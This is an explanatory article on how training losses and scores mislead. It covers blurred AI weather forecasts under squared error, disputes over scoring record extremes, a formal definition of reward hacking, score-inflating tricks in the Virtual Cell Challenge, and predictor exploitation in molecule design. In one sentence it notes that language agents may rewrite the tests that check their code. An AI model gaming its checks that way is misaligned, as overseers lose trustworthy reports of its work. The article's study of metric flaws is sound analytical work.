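The derivative of the error with respect to s, the ratio of forecast variability to real variability, is 2s − 2r, where r is the correlation between the forecast and the observations. The error is therefore lowest at s = r, so the best-scoring forecast varies less when the weather is less predictable. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (s = 1) has an error of 0.80, and one with only 60 per cent of the real variability has an error of 0.64.

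Subich and colleagues apply this to a global map by breaking it into waves of different lengths and computing the equivalents of s and r for each length. Short waves are harder to predict than long ones, especially many days ahead, so training flattens them most. AI models can therefore place a cyclone well and still make it too weak, because its path depends on air currents thousands of kilometres across, while its strength depends on a compact core.

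Subich and colleagues also tracked a coarse version of Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast during training. For waves about 400 kilometres long, the variability of its forecasts stayed close to their correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different designs and found that all those trained on squared error lost fine detail.

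### Repairs to the loss and to the training

The expected error can also be written as (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r). The first term is the penalty for having the wrong variability, and the second is the penalty for having the pattern in the wrong place. Because the second term is multiplied by s, a model can shrink it by making its weather flatter. Subich and colleagues changed that multiplier:

(s − 1)² + 2 max(s², 1)(1 − r)

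The best value of s is now 1 for any correlation below 1, so flattening the forecast brings no benefit. At a correlation of 0.6, the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the flattened one scores 0.96. The researchers apply the formula to each wavelength separately, so a model cannot make up for missing small storms by exaggerating large ones.

Fine-tuning GraphCast with this loss took about 26 GPU-days, while training a model of its size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. Its effective resolution, roughly the smallest pattern it represents realistically, improved from 1,250 kilometres to 160. The two figures use different criteria, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy, with greater losses at shorter wavelengths. The second is the approximate wavelength at which the new version's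 long forecasts showed too much variation.

The original model also made tropical cyclones too weak in its forecasts for June to September 2022, increasingly so at longer range. The new version's storms were about as strong as those in the weather analyses used as the truth, which are themselves slightly too weak. Both versions placed storms equally well. Five days ahead, both put Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position, but only the new version forecast a strong hurricane.

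A model can also learn to forecast stronger storms without a change of loss. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, kept squared error and varied the last stage of training for ECMWF's model, AIFS. In the usual method, rollout, the model forecasts from its own forecasts for up to 72 hours, and training minimises the average error over all the steps. A version fine-tuned only on six-hour steps kept most of the improvement in storm tracks, and beyond 36 hours it forecast storm pressure better than ECMWF's physics-based system. Four days before Cyclone Mocha reached a central pressure of 944 hectopascals, where lower means stronger, this version forecast 946, the physics-based system 959 and the version with rollout 971. This fits the formula, because rollout applies squared error to a less predictable future. The six-hour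 version was less accurate on ECMWF's headline scores, especially at longer range.

Weather agencies have run into the problem in their operational models. ECMWF reports that AIFS has much smaller errors than the physics-based system in cyclone position but generally larger ones in intensity. According to NOAA (2025), the US agency for weather and oceans, its AI Global Forecast System (AIGFS) is a fine-tuned GraphCast. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that when the agency put version 1.0 into operation in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model predicted cyclone tracks better than its traditional system but intensity worse.

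Version 1.1 followed on 27 July 2026. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists a change from squared error to a spherical harmonic loss, which is computed on waves over the globe. It credits the upgrade with better cyclone intensity forecasts and less blurring. The agency also changed the fine-tuning data and the rollout, and the notice doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss because it gives no separate figures for each change.

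ECMWF has tried correcting tropical cyclone forecasts without changing its weather model, AIFS. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees and a small neural network to predict AIFS's intensity errors from its forecasts. On storms from 2025, which were not in the training data, the uncorrected winds were almost 29 knots too low on average, and the corrected winds were about 2 knots too low. The correction used no satellite images or other new observations, so the AIFS forecast already contained most of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, even though its winds were too weak.

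### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Rare events contribute little to an average over all weather, so a model can lead the rankings and still forecast them badly. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each calendar month and each point on a grid over land, excluding Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, the training period for most of the AI models in the study. Any value beyond these limits in a test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set many records at neighbouring points.

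Over all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on wind speed at most lead times, and GraphCast and Fuxi also beat it on temperature. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded the old record.

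Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models cannot extrapolate well beyond their training data, which is a problem of distribution shift. They point out that the errors grow almost linearly, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. But training on squared error can also make errors grow linearly. In Subich and colleagues' simple model, the average forecast for an event is a fixed fraction of its true size. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, a realistic forecast falls short of an extreme by 10 per cent on average, and a forecast that minimises squared error falls short by 19 per cent. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to the size of the event, even if the training data contain many similar events. We therefore can't tell from the linear growth alone how much of the error comes from extrapolation and how much from the loss.

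### Scoring only the events that happened

Testing forecasts only on days when a record occurs also ignores false alarms, so someone who predicts a record every day will do well. This is the forecaster's dilemma, and the analyst who dropped the days without sales ran into the same problem. If forecasts are scored by squared error only on days when the outcome Y exceeds a threshold t, the best-scoring forecast is E[Y | Y > t], which is above t however unlikely Y is to exceed it.

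Biegert, Zhang and colleagues examined how much this matters by comparing HRES with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora adapted for operational use, on weather records set in 2022. Aurora, which Microsoft pretrained on several datasets, is the closest of the three to a general foundation model. The table shows how well each model forecast heat and wind records one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat alarms that were false | Heat records forecast for each one observed | Wind records missed | Wind alarms that were false |
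|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% |

HRES caught more records than any AI model, but about two-thirds of its heat alarms were false. Aurora raised far fewer alarms, and most were correct, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the heat records.

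The ranking then depended on the measure. HRES generally came first when forecasts were scored only on records that happened, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms as well as misses, and HRES came last by a wide margin at longer lead times. This measure penalises false alarms more heavily than equivalent misses. If the old record is 40 degrees, a forecast of 39 when the temperature reaches 41 gets a penalty of 1 point, but a forecast of 41 when it reaches 39 gets a penalty of 3. A health service that fears an unannounced heatwave more than an unnecessary warning would want those penalties reversed. The measure is also consistent for the mean, which arguably favours models trained on squared error.

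The researchers also compared the models after recalibrating each one's forecasts into probabilities that matched what had happened after similar forecasts. HRES then no longer led consistently. A separate breakdown of the threshold-weighted scores suggested that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming extremes, with Pangu-Weather's containing slightly less. The models differed mostly in how readily they forecast a record.

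This weakens the claim that physics-based models are simply better at extremes, but doesn't refute it. Zhang and colleagues anticipated the dilemma and added tests that count false alarms. For any given share of records caught, HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. HRES also did better when both models had forecast a record, and choosing cases by the forecast avoids the dilemma. The two studies used different years, and the later one scored every model against the same data. These differences might explain part of the disagreement.

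They agree that these AI models forecast too few records. If the models do hold similar information, a weather service could compensate by issuing a heat warning when an AI forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. It would have to base that margin on past forecasts and its own view of how much harm a missed heatwave does.

### Forecasting the range of outcomes

Another remedy is to stop asking for a single number. A probabilistic model outputs a distribution, and developers can train it on a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is best when the forecast distribution is the true one. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

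CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is z or less and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so in the shop a forecast of 0 still scores 2.0 on average and a forecast of 2 still scores 2.4. A forecast of "60 per cent chance of 0, 40 per cent chance of 5" averages 1.2, the lowest average any forecast can achieve. It also gives the shop the probabilities it needs to decide how many to stock.

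Probabilistic weather models usually produce an ensemble, which is a set of possible futures. In the two-town example, half the members could show a full-strength storm in one town and half in the other. Their average would be as blurred as before, but a forecaster could see from the individual members that a severe storm was coming and that its location was uncertain.

The strongest evidence for such models comes from hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model that forecasts the global weather and each storm's track, strength and wind structure. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. A hurricane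 researcher quoted in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) said that by the end of that season the model was among the best at predicting both the path and the strength of storms. For 2026 Google DeepMind raised the number of scenarios for each storm from 50 to 1,000 to include rare cases such as sudden strengthening.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and about matched them on intensity. An aid that combines several models and corrects their biases was even more accurate on intensity. AI models trained on weather data can therefore forecast strong storms, so the first GraphCast did not forecast weak hurricanes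 because of a limit of the technology.

Data on real storms may have mattered as much as the probabilistic loss. Google DeepMind also trained its model to predict the observed strength of storms, using expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms. ECMWF trains its own AI ensemble on a version of the CRPS, yet Lowry warns that the hurricanes it forecasts are still too weak. Maier-Gerber and colleagues partly blame AIFS's coarse grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart, but Google DeepMind's model uses the same spacing.

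Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because these models learn from the same historical data. However, they tested only models that give a single forecast.

### Whether a model that obeys its loss is gaming it

A blurred storm is the correct output for a model trained to minimise squared error. As with the hospital's cost predictor, whether that objective is wrong depends on how the forecast will be used. A gas supplier estimating tomorrow's national heating demand may want exactly the mean temperature, but a forecast that averages a hurricane with a calm day is useless to an official deciding whether to evacuate an island.

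In the official's case, the blurred storm also counts as specification gaming in the broad sense, since the model scores well while defeating the purpose of the forecast. Philippé and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing directly whether better optimisation makes things worse, because rollout raised the headline scores and weakened the storms. The harm comes from minimising squared error while the future is uncertain, so it shrinks as that uncertainty falls. A perfect predictor of the weather would have r = 1, so its best s would also be 1 and its storms would have their full strength. The hospital algorithm is different, because it would pass over sick patients even if it predicted medical spending perfectly.

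"Misspecified loss" is a more useful description of this blurring than "gaming", which misleadingly implies that the model exploited a loophole. Meteorologists knew about the double penalty decades before anyone trained GraphCast, and the blurring can be predicted from the formula. The term also identifies what developers can change, which is the loss, as the National Weather Service did with AIGFS.

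The word "gaming" fits better when people exploit the measure. Anyone with a physics-based forecast whose correlation with the truth is 0.6 can multiply its departures from normal by 0.6 and cut its squared error from 0.80 to 0.64. The rescaled forecast contains no new information and is worse for warning people about storms, but it would rank higher. Some entrants in the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond to genetic changes, similarly raised their scores by rescaling predictions. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers tested for this effect by repeating their comparison with optimally blurred forecasts, and found that smoothing did not fully explain GraphCast's advantage.

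## Specification gaming and reward hacking of scores

Rescaling a weather forecast in a way that lowers its squared error but worsens storm warnings is a simple case of reward hacking. Much of the current work on reward hacking concerns language agents, which may, for example, rewrite the tests that check their code. The definition also covers scientific contests and drug design.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal version. Call the true reward R and the proxy P. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that it earns. The proxy is hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

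J_P(π₂) > J_P(π₁) and J_R(π₂) < J_R(π₁)

so that switching from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition presupposes a true objective, a proxy for it and a search that compares policies by the proxy. The searcher may be a training run, a design algorithm or a team of people.

Almost every proxy is hackable. The reward that a policy earns is a weighted sum of the rewards for its actions, where the weights are how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy reward J_P and the true reward J_R are therefore both linear in those frequencies. If both vary, and they don't increase in exactly the same direction, some change in policy raises J_P while lowering J_R. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may randomise freely, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward or one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite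 list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist.

A label that fits nearly every score can't separate the bad ones from the good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition needs two more conditions. The proxy must have been a reasonable stand-in to begin with, since someone who maximises the exact opposite of the true reward has hacked nothing. The true reward must also fall below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy π_ref, and it is hackable if

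J_R(π*) < J_R(π_ref)

where π* is the policy that maximises the proxy. Suppose a chemist starts with a compound of potency 5 and a proxy leads her to one of potency 8, past another of potency 10 that the proxy had underrated. Skalse and colleagues' definition calls that proxy hackable. Under the later one no reward hacking has occurred, because the search left her better off than before.

### Three scores for a virtual cell

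The best-documented case in scientific modelling is the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. It tested predictions of how cells respond when a gene is silenced. The organisers silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured the activity of about 18,000 genes in each cell. They gave entrants the results for 150 of the 300 genes, used 50 for a public leaderboard and kept 100 for the final test. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the aim as a model that can stand in for the laboratory experiment well enough to guide discovery. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and the first prize was $100,000.

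An entry consisted of predicted cells for each silenced gene, and three measures stood in for that intent:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured activity over all genes.
- The differential expression score (DES) is the share of genes whose activity really changed that the entry also shows as changed.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) checks whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene lies closer to the measured effect of silencing that gene than to the measured effects of silencing others. A perfect entry gets 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

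The contest compared each measure with a baseline that predicts the same average effect whichever gene is silenced. lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, gives the baseline values as 0.027 for MAE, 0.106 for DES and 0.514 for PDS. The scoring rule that LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes in words amounts to

points for DES or PDS = max(0, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline))

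points for MAE = max(0, (baseline − error) / baseline)

and the final score is the average of the three. Raising the PDS by 0.1 therefore added about 0.069 to the final score, while raising the DES by 0.1 added only 0.037. The team that finished second had noticed this and built its entry around it.

The MAE formula's floor of zero did the most damage, because an entry worse than the baseline got no points for MAE, whether it was slightly worse or a hundred times worse. Hardly anyone could beat the baseline on MAE, since silencing one gene leaves most others almost unchanged and error measures of this type favour averages. lcmchris quotes the organisers' reasonable explanation that a model that does badly on one measure may still do well on the others. But a team that had given up on MAE could distort its predictions as much as it liked without lowering its MAE score further.

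LaPierre, who took part, reports that the winning entry's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that this was the lowest among the top ten. Without the floor at zero, an error 37 times the baseline would have earned −36 points for MAE, and even perfect marks on the other two measures would have left a final score of about −11. All of the top 50 entries would have scored below zero.

### Gaining points by predicting effects that are too large

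The PDS used the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences over all genes. In a two-gene example, the true effect of silencing a gene is (4, 1), the true effect of silencing a different gene is (0.5, 1), and a model predicts (1, 0) for the first.

| Prediction | Distance to true effect | Distance to rival effect | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Multiplied by 4: (4, 0) | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
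| Multiplied by 10: (10, 0) | 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 |

At its original size, the prediction is closer to the rival than to the true effect, so it fails the test. Multiplied by ten, it is closer to the true effect than to the rival, but its error rises from 2.0 to 3.5. In the middle row, a moderate enlargement improves both measures. The original prediction was too small, so the team had good reason to enlarge it, but the PDS gives no reason to stop at a factor of four.

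Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked out what happens as the multiplier c grows. Write p for the predicted effect, t for the true one and r for the rival, with a subscript j for each gene. Once c is large enough,

|c·pⱼ − tⱼ| = c|pⱼ| − sign(pⱼ)·tⱼ

and the same holds with r in place of t. The term c|pⱼ| appears in both distances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

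d(cp, t) − d(cp, r) → Σⱼ sign(pⱼ)(rⱼ − tⱼ)

In the example, the first gene contributes 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 and the second contributes nothing, because its predicted effect is zero and both real effects are 1. The total of −3.5 accounts for the gap between 7 and 10.5. In the limit, the sizes of the predicted effects no longer matter, and the ranking depends on whether the model predicts the right direction, up or down, for the genes that really move. With straight-line distance, the ranking similarly depends in the limit on the angle between the prediction and the real effects.

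Liu and colleagues also tested this on real data. They used the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in a leukaemia cell line as "predictions" of the effects of silencing the same genes in the stem cells. Under the L1 distance, these predictions scored just above 0.5, close to guessing. Comparing only directions raised the score to nearly 0.8. Multiplying the predictions by increasingly large constants made the L1 score rise steeply and then level off.

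### Random data and constant predictions

Other tricks needed no biology. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that entrants discovered shortly before the deadline that increasing the variance of their predictions, or replacing each count n with log(1 + n), could multiply their scores. Random data treated this way sometimes scored better than the top models.

Chu explains in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* how the logarithm raised the DES. Entrants submitted their own untreated control cells alongside the predicted ones, and the scoring software looked for genes that differed between the two. If the controls stay as raw counts while the predicted cells go through the logarithm, a gene with a count of 100 drops to 4.6 and a gene with a count of 1 drops to 0.7, so every gene appears to have changed. When an entry shows too many changed genes, the software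 keeps only those with the largest apparent change, which here are the most active ones. These genes also change most often in the real experiments, so the entry gets many of them right without using any information about which gene was silenced.

The organisers updated the software to reject entries that mixed the two scales. Chu then found a way round the update by setting all the control cells close to zero and using the same average profile for every silenced gene. On the training data, this raised the DES to 0.32, three times the baseline, and left the other two measures near their baselines. Chu thought of it too late to try it on the leaderboard.

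For comparison, LaPierre split the real cells into two halves and scored one half against the other. The DES was only about 0.39, and a prediction that never varied scored surprisingly close to that. The statistical test behind the score ranks genes by activity, and one or two stray readings can move a nearly silent gene past thousands of others, so much of the reference answer was noise.

A software error also inflated some scores. Because of a misplaced absolute value, the PDS did not account for whether a gene's activity went up or down. When the organisers corrected this in October, one of Chu's entries fell from 9.4 points out of 100 to 5.8. The scaling trick did not depend on this bug, since it worked on the correctly calculated PDS.

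### Two readings of the same trick

Liu and colleagues argue that scaling is an inherent property of distances that combine size and direction, not "hacking". They also doubt that the size of an effect deserves much weight, since it depends on how well the silencing worked and how analysts process the data. Two common ways of processing the same raw counts gave effects with similar directions but very different sizes.

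Liu and colleagues, competing as Team Outlier, won third place with a method that multiplied its predictions by a constant tuned to the PDS. They acknowledge that enlarging predictions can artificially inflate the score, and they propose ways to prevent this. LaPierre is more critical, arguing that the enlarged predictions did not represent realistic gene activity and that contestants gamed both the PDS and the DES extensively. Some leading entrants named their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion", which suggests they agreed with him.

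The formal definition can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about the true reward, R. If the objective is to predict how active each gene will be, going from (1, 0) to (10, 0) raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the objective is to get the directions right, multiplying by ten leaves the true reward unchanged. The organisers' stated aim of replacing an experiment seems to require both. Still, a team that multiplied everything by a known constant can divide by it to recover its original prediction. Nobody can recover a prediction from Chu's constant profile, so it is a much clearer case of specification gaming.

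*PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the final-test results of its own model beside those of three other leading entries. The last column applies the contest's rule with baselines from lcmchris, which may differ slightly from those for the final test.

| Entry | DES | PDS | MAE | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRiMeFlow | 0.228 | 0.747 | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Shippers | 0.354 | 0.699 | 0.231 | 0.22 |
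| Mean Predictors | 0.305 | 0.741 | 6.723 | 0.23 |
| xBio | 0.305 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.28 |

PRiMeFlow has the smallest error of the four entries but the lowest contest score. Mean Predictors scored higher with an error 78 times as large. Four entries are too few to establish a trend, and the other three found more of the changed genes, at least according to their scores. But the contest was meant to find a substitute for an experiment, so it probably should not have ranked an entry with an error of 6.7 above PRiMeFlow.

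### The organisers' repairs and the 2026 contest

Arc Institute didn't want to change the rules halfway through, so it added a second $100,000 prize, the Generalist Prize. It took the 50 final entries with the highest contest scores, ranked them on seven measures and gave the prize to the one with the best average rank, PRiMeFlow from the biotechnology company Altos Labs.

The new prize was harder to game but kept a version of the old flaw. An entry that falls from first to last among 50 on one of the seven measures worsens its average rank by only seven places, no matter how large its error is. Yan and colleagues chose the other three entries in their comparison for their top places on the Generalist leaderboard, so even Mean Predictors did well there. An entry also had to score well on the original measures to be considered.

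The winners of the main prizes combined knowledge of biology with close attention to the score. BioMap Research, which came first, combined a pretrained single-cell model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data, and trained the result on a mixture of the PDS, the DES and a little MAE. The runner-up, from Sichuan University, used a fairly simple neural network on averaged cells. Team Outlier combined measured effects from other cell lines before applying its multiplier.

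Liu and colleagues suggest two changes to the PDS. The first compares only directions, so multiplying predictions by a constant no longer raises the score, but high scores may become too easy to get. The second, stricter change rescales every prediction to the length of the true effect before measuring distances. On the leukaemia data, this left the score near 0.5, so it would have given little credit to predictions whose directions were informative.

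Another proposal replaces the distance with a trained classifier. In *Score Distributions, Not Cells*, Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) train a model to identify the silenced gene from a single cell, then average its outputs over all the cells. On the challenge's data, this identified the right gene more reliably than the PDS did. But they tested it only on real cells, not on predictions designed to raise the score, and contestants could search for predictions that exploit the classifier's errors.

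By the next round, Arc Institute had accepted much of the criticism. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) concedes that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". The new contest scored entries on six measures and set a harder task. Entrants had to predict the effects of silencing genes in cell lines for which they saw only untreated cells. The leaderboard used three of these lines, and the final test used three others.

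Illumina (2026), the gene-sequencing company, announced its victory on 19 November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.4399, well ahead of the 0.3348 of the runner-up, FlowState. It also reports Arc's own analysis of the leading models, which had two conspicuous faults:

- They predicted too many changes. Silencing a gene in the leaderboard's cell lines typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500.
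- They made different cell lines respond too much alike. The similarity between lines was 0.77 to 0.89 in the predictions and 0.55 in the measurements.

A winning model overstated the number of changed genes more than tenfold, so a model can still do well on the broader panel despite some kinds of large error. This doesn't show that anyone exploited the panel on purpose, because a model built in good faith can make the same mistake. Small details of an entry also still affected the ranking. Arc found that changing only how a model generates individual cells, with the average prediction held fixed, could move the score by 0.004, and third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart.

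### Simple baselines for single-cell foundation models

The argument over scores matters for the larger question of whether foundation models of cells have learned anything that simpler methods miss. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) tested five single-cell foundation models and two other deep learning models on cells in which experimenters had activated two genes at once. As Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) summarises the result, every model had a larger error than a baseline that adds together the effects of activating each gene alone, and none beat a prediction that nothing changes.

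The main reply is that the measures are at fault. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, explains that most genes barely respond, so a model that always outputs the same profile will score well on almost any measure of overall closeness. Interfering with any gene also tends to disturb the cell in general ways, such as by causing stress. A model can predict this shared response and look accurate without using any information about which gene the experimenters chose.

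Two groups have proposed corrections. The Systema framework removes the shared response by measuring each effect against the average of all the treated cells, rather than against untreated cells as earlier work did. Mejia and colleagues give more weight to the genes that respond to the particular treatment. Palla finds both convincing as ways to expose a model that always predicts the average, but cautions that the new reference point depends on which treatments the analyst includes. Including the test cases leaks them into the measure, while excluding them means that results from different splits of the data are no longer comparable.

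Results for PRiMeFlow, which is newer than those seven models, show how much a comparison with simple models can depend on the measure. On another test with pairs of genes, it recovered 54 per cent of the most strongly changed genes, compared with 2 per cent for a linear additive model. But two other simple models beat it on a measure of whether each prediction resembles its own treatment more than the others. The 54 per cent also needs qualifying, because a gene counts as changed only if it stands out from the variation between cells, and Yan and colleagues attribute the result to their model's realistic variation.

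Simple methods also did well on the PDS, on which a constant prediction gets only about 0.5, so poor measures can't fully explain their success. LaPierre entered a regression that starts from published experiments in other cells. It assumes that if silencing two genes had similar effects in those cells, their effects will be similar in the stem cells too. It came 38th in the challenge and first of all entries on one of the correlation measures, ahead of every deep learning model he had built. He suspects that the large models often learn the same similarities less directly, though he says he can't prove it. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes another high-placed regression and argues for judging such models by the applications they serve.

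The 2026 contest supports the same conclusion. DeepTech深科技 reports that 277 of the 300 test genes already appeared in a public screen of one leukaemia cell line, and that the top five teams all started from measured effects in other cells. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, took second place with public data and no pretrained foundation model. Xaira Therapeutics came third with X-Cell, a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but corrected its output with measured effects before submitting. A foundation model can therefore contribute to a strong entry, but nobody has yet shown in this contest that one can win without relying on the experiments it is supposed to replace.

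### Molecules designed against a predictor

In drug design the searcher is usually an algorithm. Chemists train a predictor on molecules whose potency they have measured. A generator, which is a program that proposes new molecules, then sends its candidates to the predictor and learns to propose more of the ones that score well. The prediction is the proxy and the real potency is the true objective:

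prediction(x) = potency(x) + error(x)

A search for the highest prediction favours molecules with high potency or a large positive error. Even if the errors average zero over all molecules, their average is positive over the ones that the search selects. Suppose potency and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The best-scoring of a million candidates will then have a prediction about 6.9 standard deviations above the average potency and a real potency about 3.4 above it, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

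That is disappointing but harmless, since searching through more candidates still finds better molecules. The true objective falls only if the errors grow as the search moves away from the training data. For example, let x be the amount of an oily group that a chemist adds to a molecule. The group helps the molecule bind to its target, but too much of it stops the molecule dissolving, so the true potency is 4x − x². All the training molecules have x between 0 and 1, and the predictor has learned the straight line 3x. Its error in that range is at most 0.25, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

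| x | Predicted potency | True potency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

The predictor's scores rise over the whole range of x, but the search improves the molecules only up to x = 2. Beyond x = 3, the molecules are worse than the best one in the training data, which meets even the stricter definition of reward hacking when the training molecules are the reference.

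Experiments have found such a gap. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, trained separate predictors on two halves of the data for a drug target. They optimised a generator against one predictor and used the other as a check, and the optimised score rose above the check score. Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, argued that the predictors were at fault, not the generator. They found that with suitable predictors, the generated molecules scored well on both. The two findings are compatible, because a generator can exploit only the errors that a predictor makes. Both studies used another model as the check, so neither measured how the molecules would behave in a laboratory test.

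The usual remedy is to keep the search where the predictor is reliable. Yoshizawa and colleagues (2025) present the method DyRAMO in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. They used it to design candidate cancer drugs with three predicted properties: inhibition of the protein EGFR, stability in the body and the ability to cross cell membranes. A molecule is rewarded only if it is similar enough to the training data of all three predictors.

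The required similarity is hard to set because the generator can produce molecules like the one at x = 4 if it is too low, and there may be no molecule that qualifies for all three predictors at once if it is too high. DyRAMO tries different combinations of thresholds, using the results to pick the next one, to find a combination that keeps both the predicted properties and the required similarity high. The molecules it designed included an already approved drug, which suggests that the search stayed among realistic molecules, though making and testing a new one would be stronger evidence.

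Any such limit can exclude better options. In the example, a chemist who never goes beyond x = 1 gets a potency of 3 and misses the 4 available at x = 2. Protein designers face the same trade-off. A predictor trained on variants with a few mutations may give high scores to a sequence with fifty, which might not fold. Designers often limit the search with a pretrained protein model, because this foundation model gives a low probability to sequences unlike those in nature.

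A tabular foundation model is an obvious candidate for the predictor when chemists have measured only a few hundred molecules. Its errors may well be smaller than a conventional model's, but the search will still steer the generator towards the largest ones, so average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on the molecules a search finds. To compare the two kinds of predictor, chemists would have to run the same generator against each, then synthesise and measure the molecules each search produced. Refitting the predictor with those measurements would also correct some of its errors. A measurement at x = 3 would give 3 where the model predicted 9, and a curve refitted with that point would steer the next search back towards x = 2.

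## Benchmark scores earned on data already seen

Some contestants in the Virtual Cell Challenge inflated their scores on purpose. A foundation model's score can also be too high by accident, because its pretraining data revealed the test answers. A zero-shot score, such as Chronos-2's on GIFT-Eval, is meant to measure how well a model forecasts series that were not in its training data. An analyst who fits a conventional model to one dataset knows which rows were held back for the test, but a foundation model's developer may not know which series are test data, because developers gather huge numbers of public series, often from the archives that benchmark designers also use.

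This can go wrong in two ways. In direct leakage, the test series itself is in the pretraining data. In indirect leakage, the pretraining data contain other series that the same events moved in the same period. (Practitioners also speak of leakage when an input column gives away the answer, which is a kind of shortcut.)

### Two shops in one lockdown

Suppose two bakeries in one town each sell about 100 loaves a day. A lockdown then cuts sales by 60 at both. In April bakery A sells 40 a day and bakery B sells 45, which is its usual level, plus the shared shock, plus a little luck of its own:

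45 = 100 − 60 + 5

A benchmark gives a model B's sales up to just before the lockdown and scores its forecasts for April. In an idealised case, the result depends on what the model saw in pretraining.

| April sales in the pretraining data | Forecast for B | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bakery's | 100 | 55 |
| Bakery A's | 40 | 5 |
| Bakery B's | 45 | 0 |

When its pretraining data includes A's sales, the model can match the panic buying at the end of B's history to the same burst at A and predict the same collapse. A search for duplicates would find nothing, because none of B's sales were in the pretraining data. But B's owner has to forecast the next shock before any shop has recorded it, and the error may then be 55 again.

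### Overlap in published models

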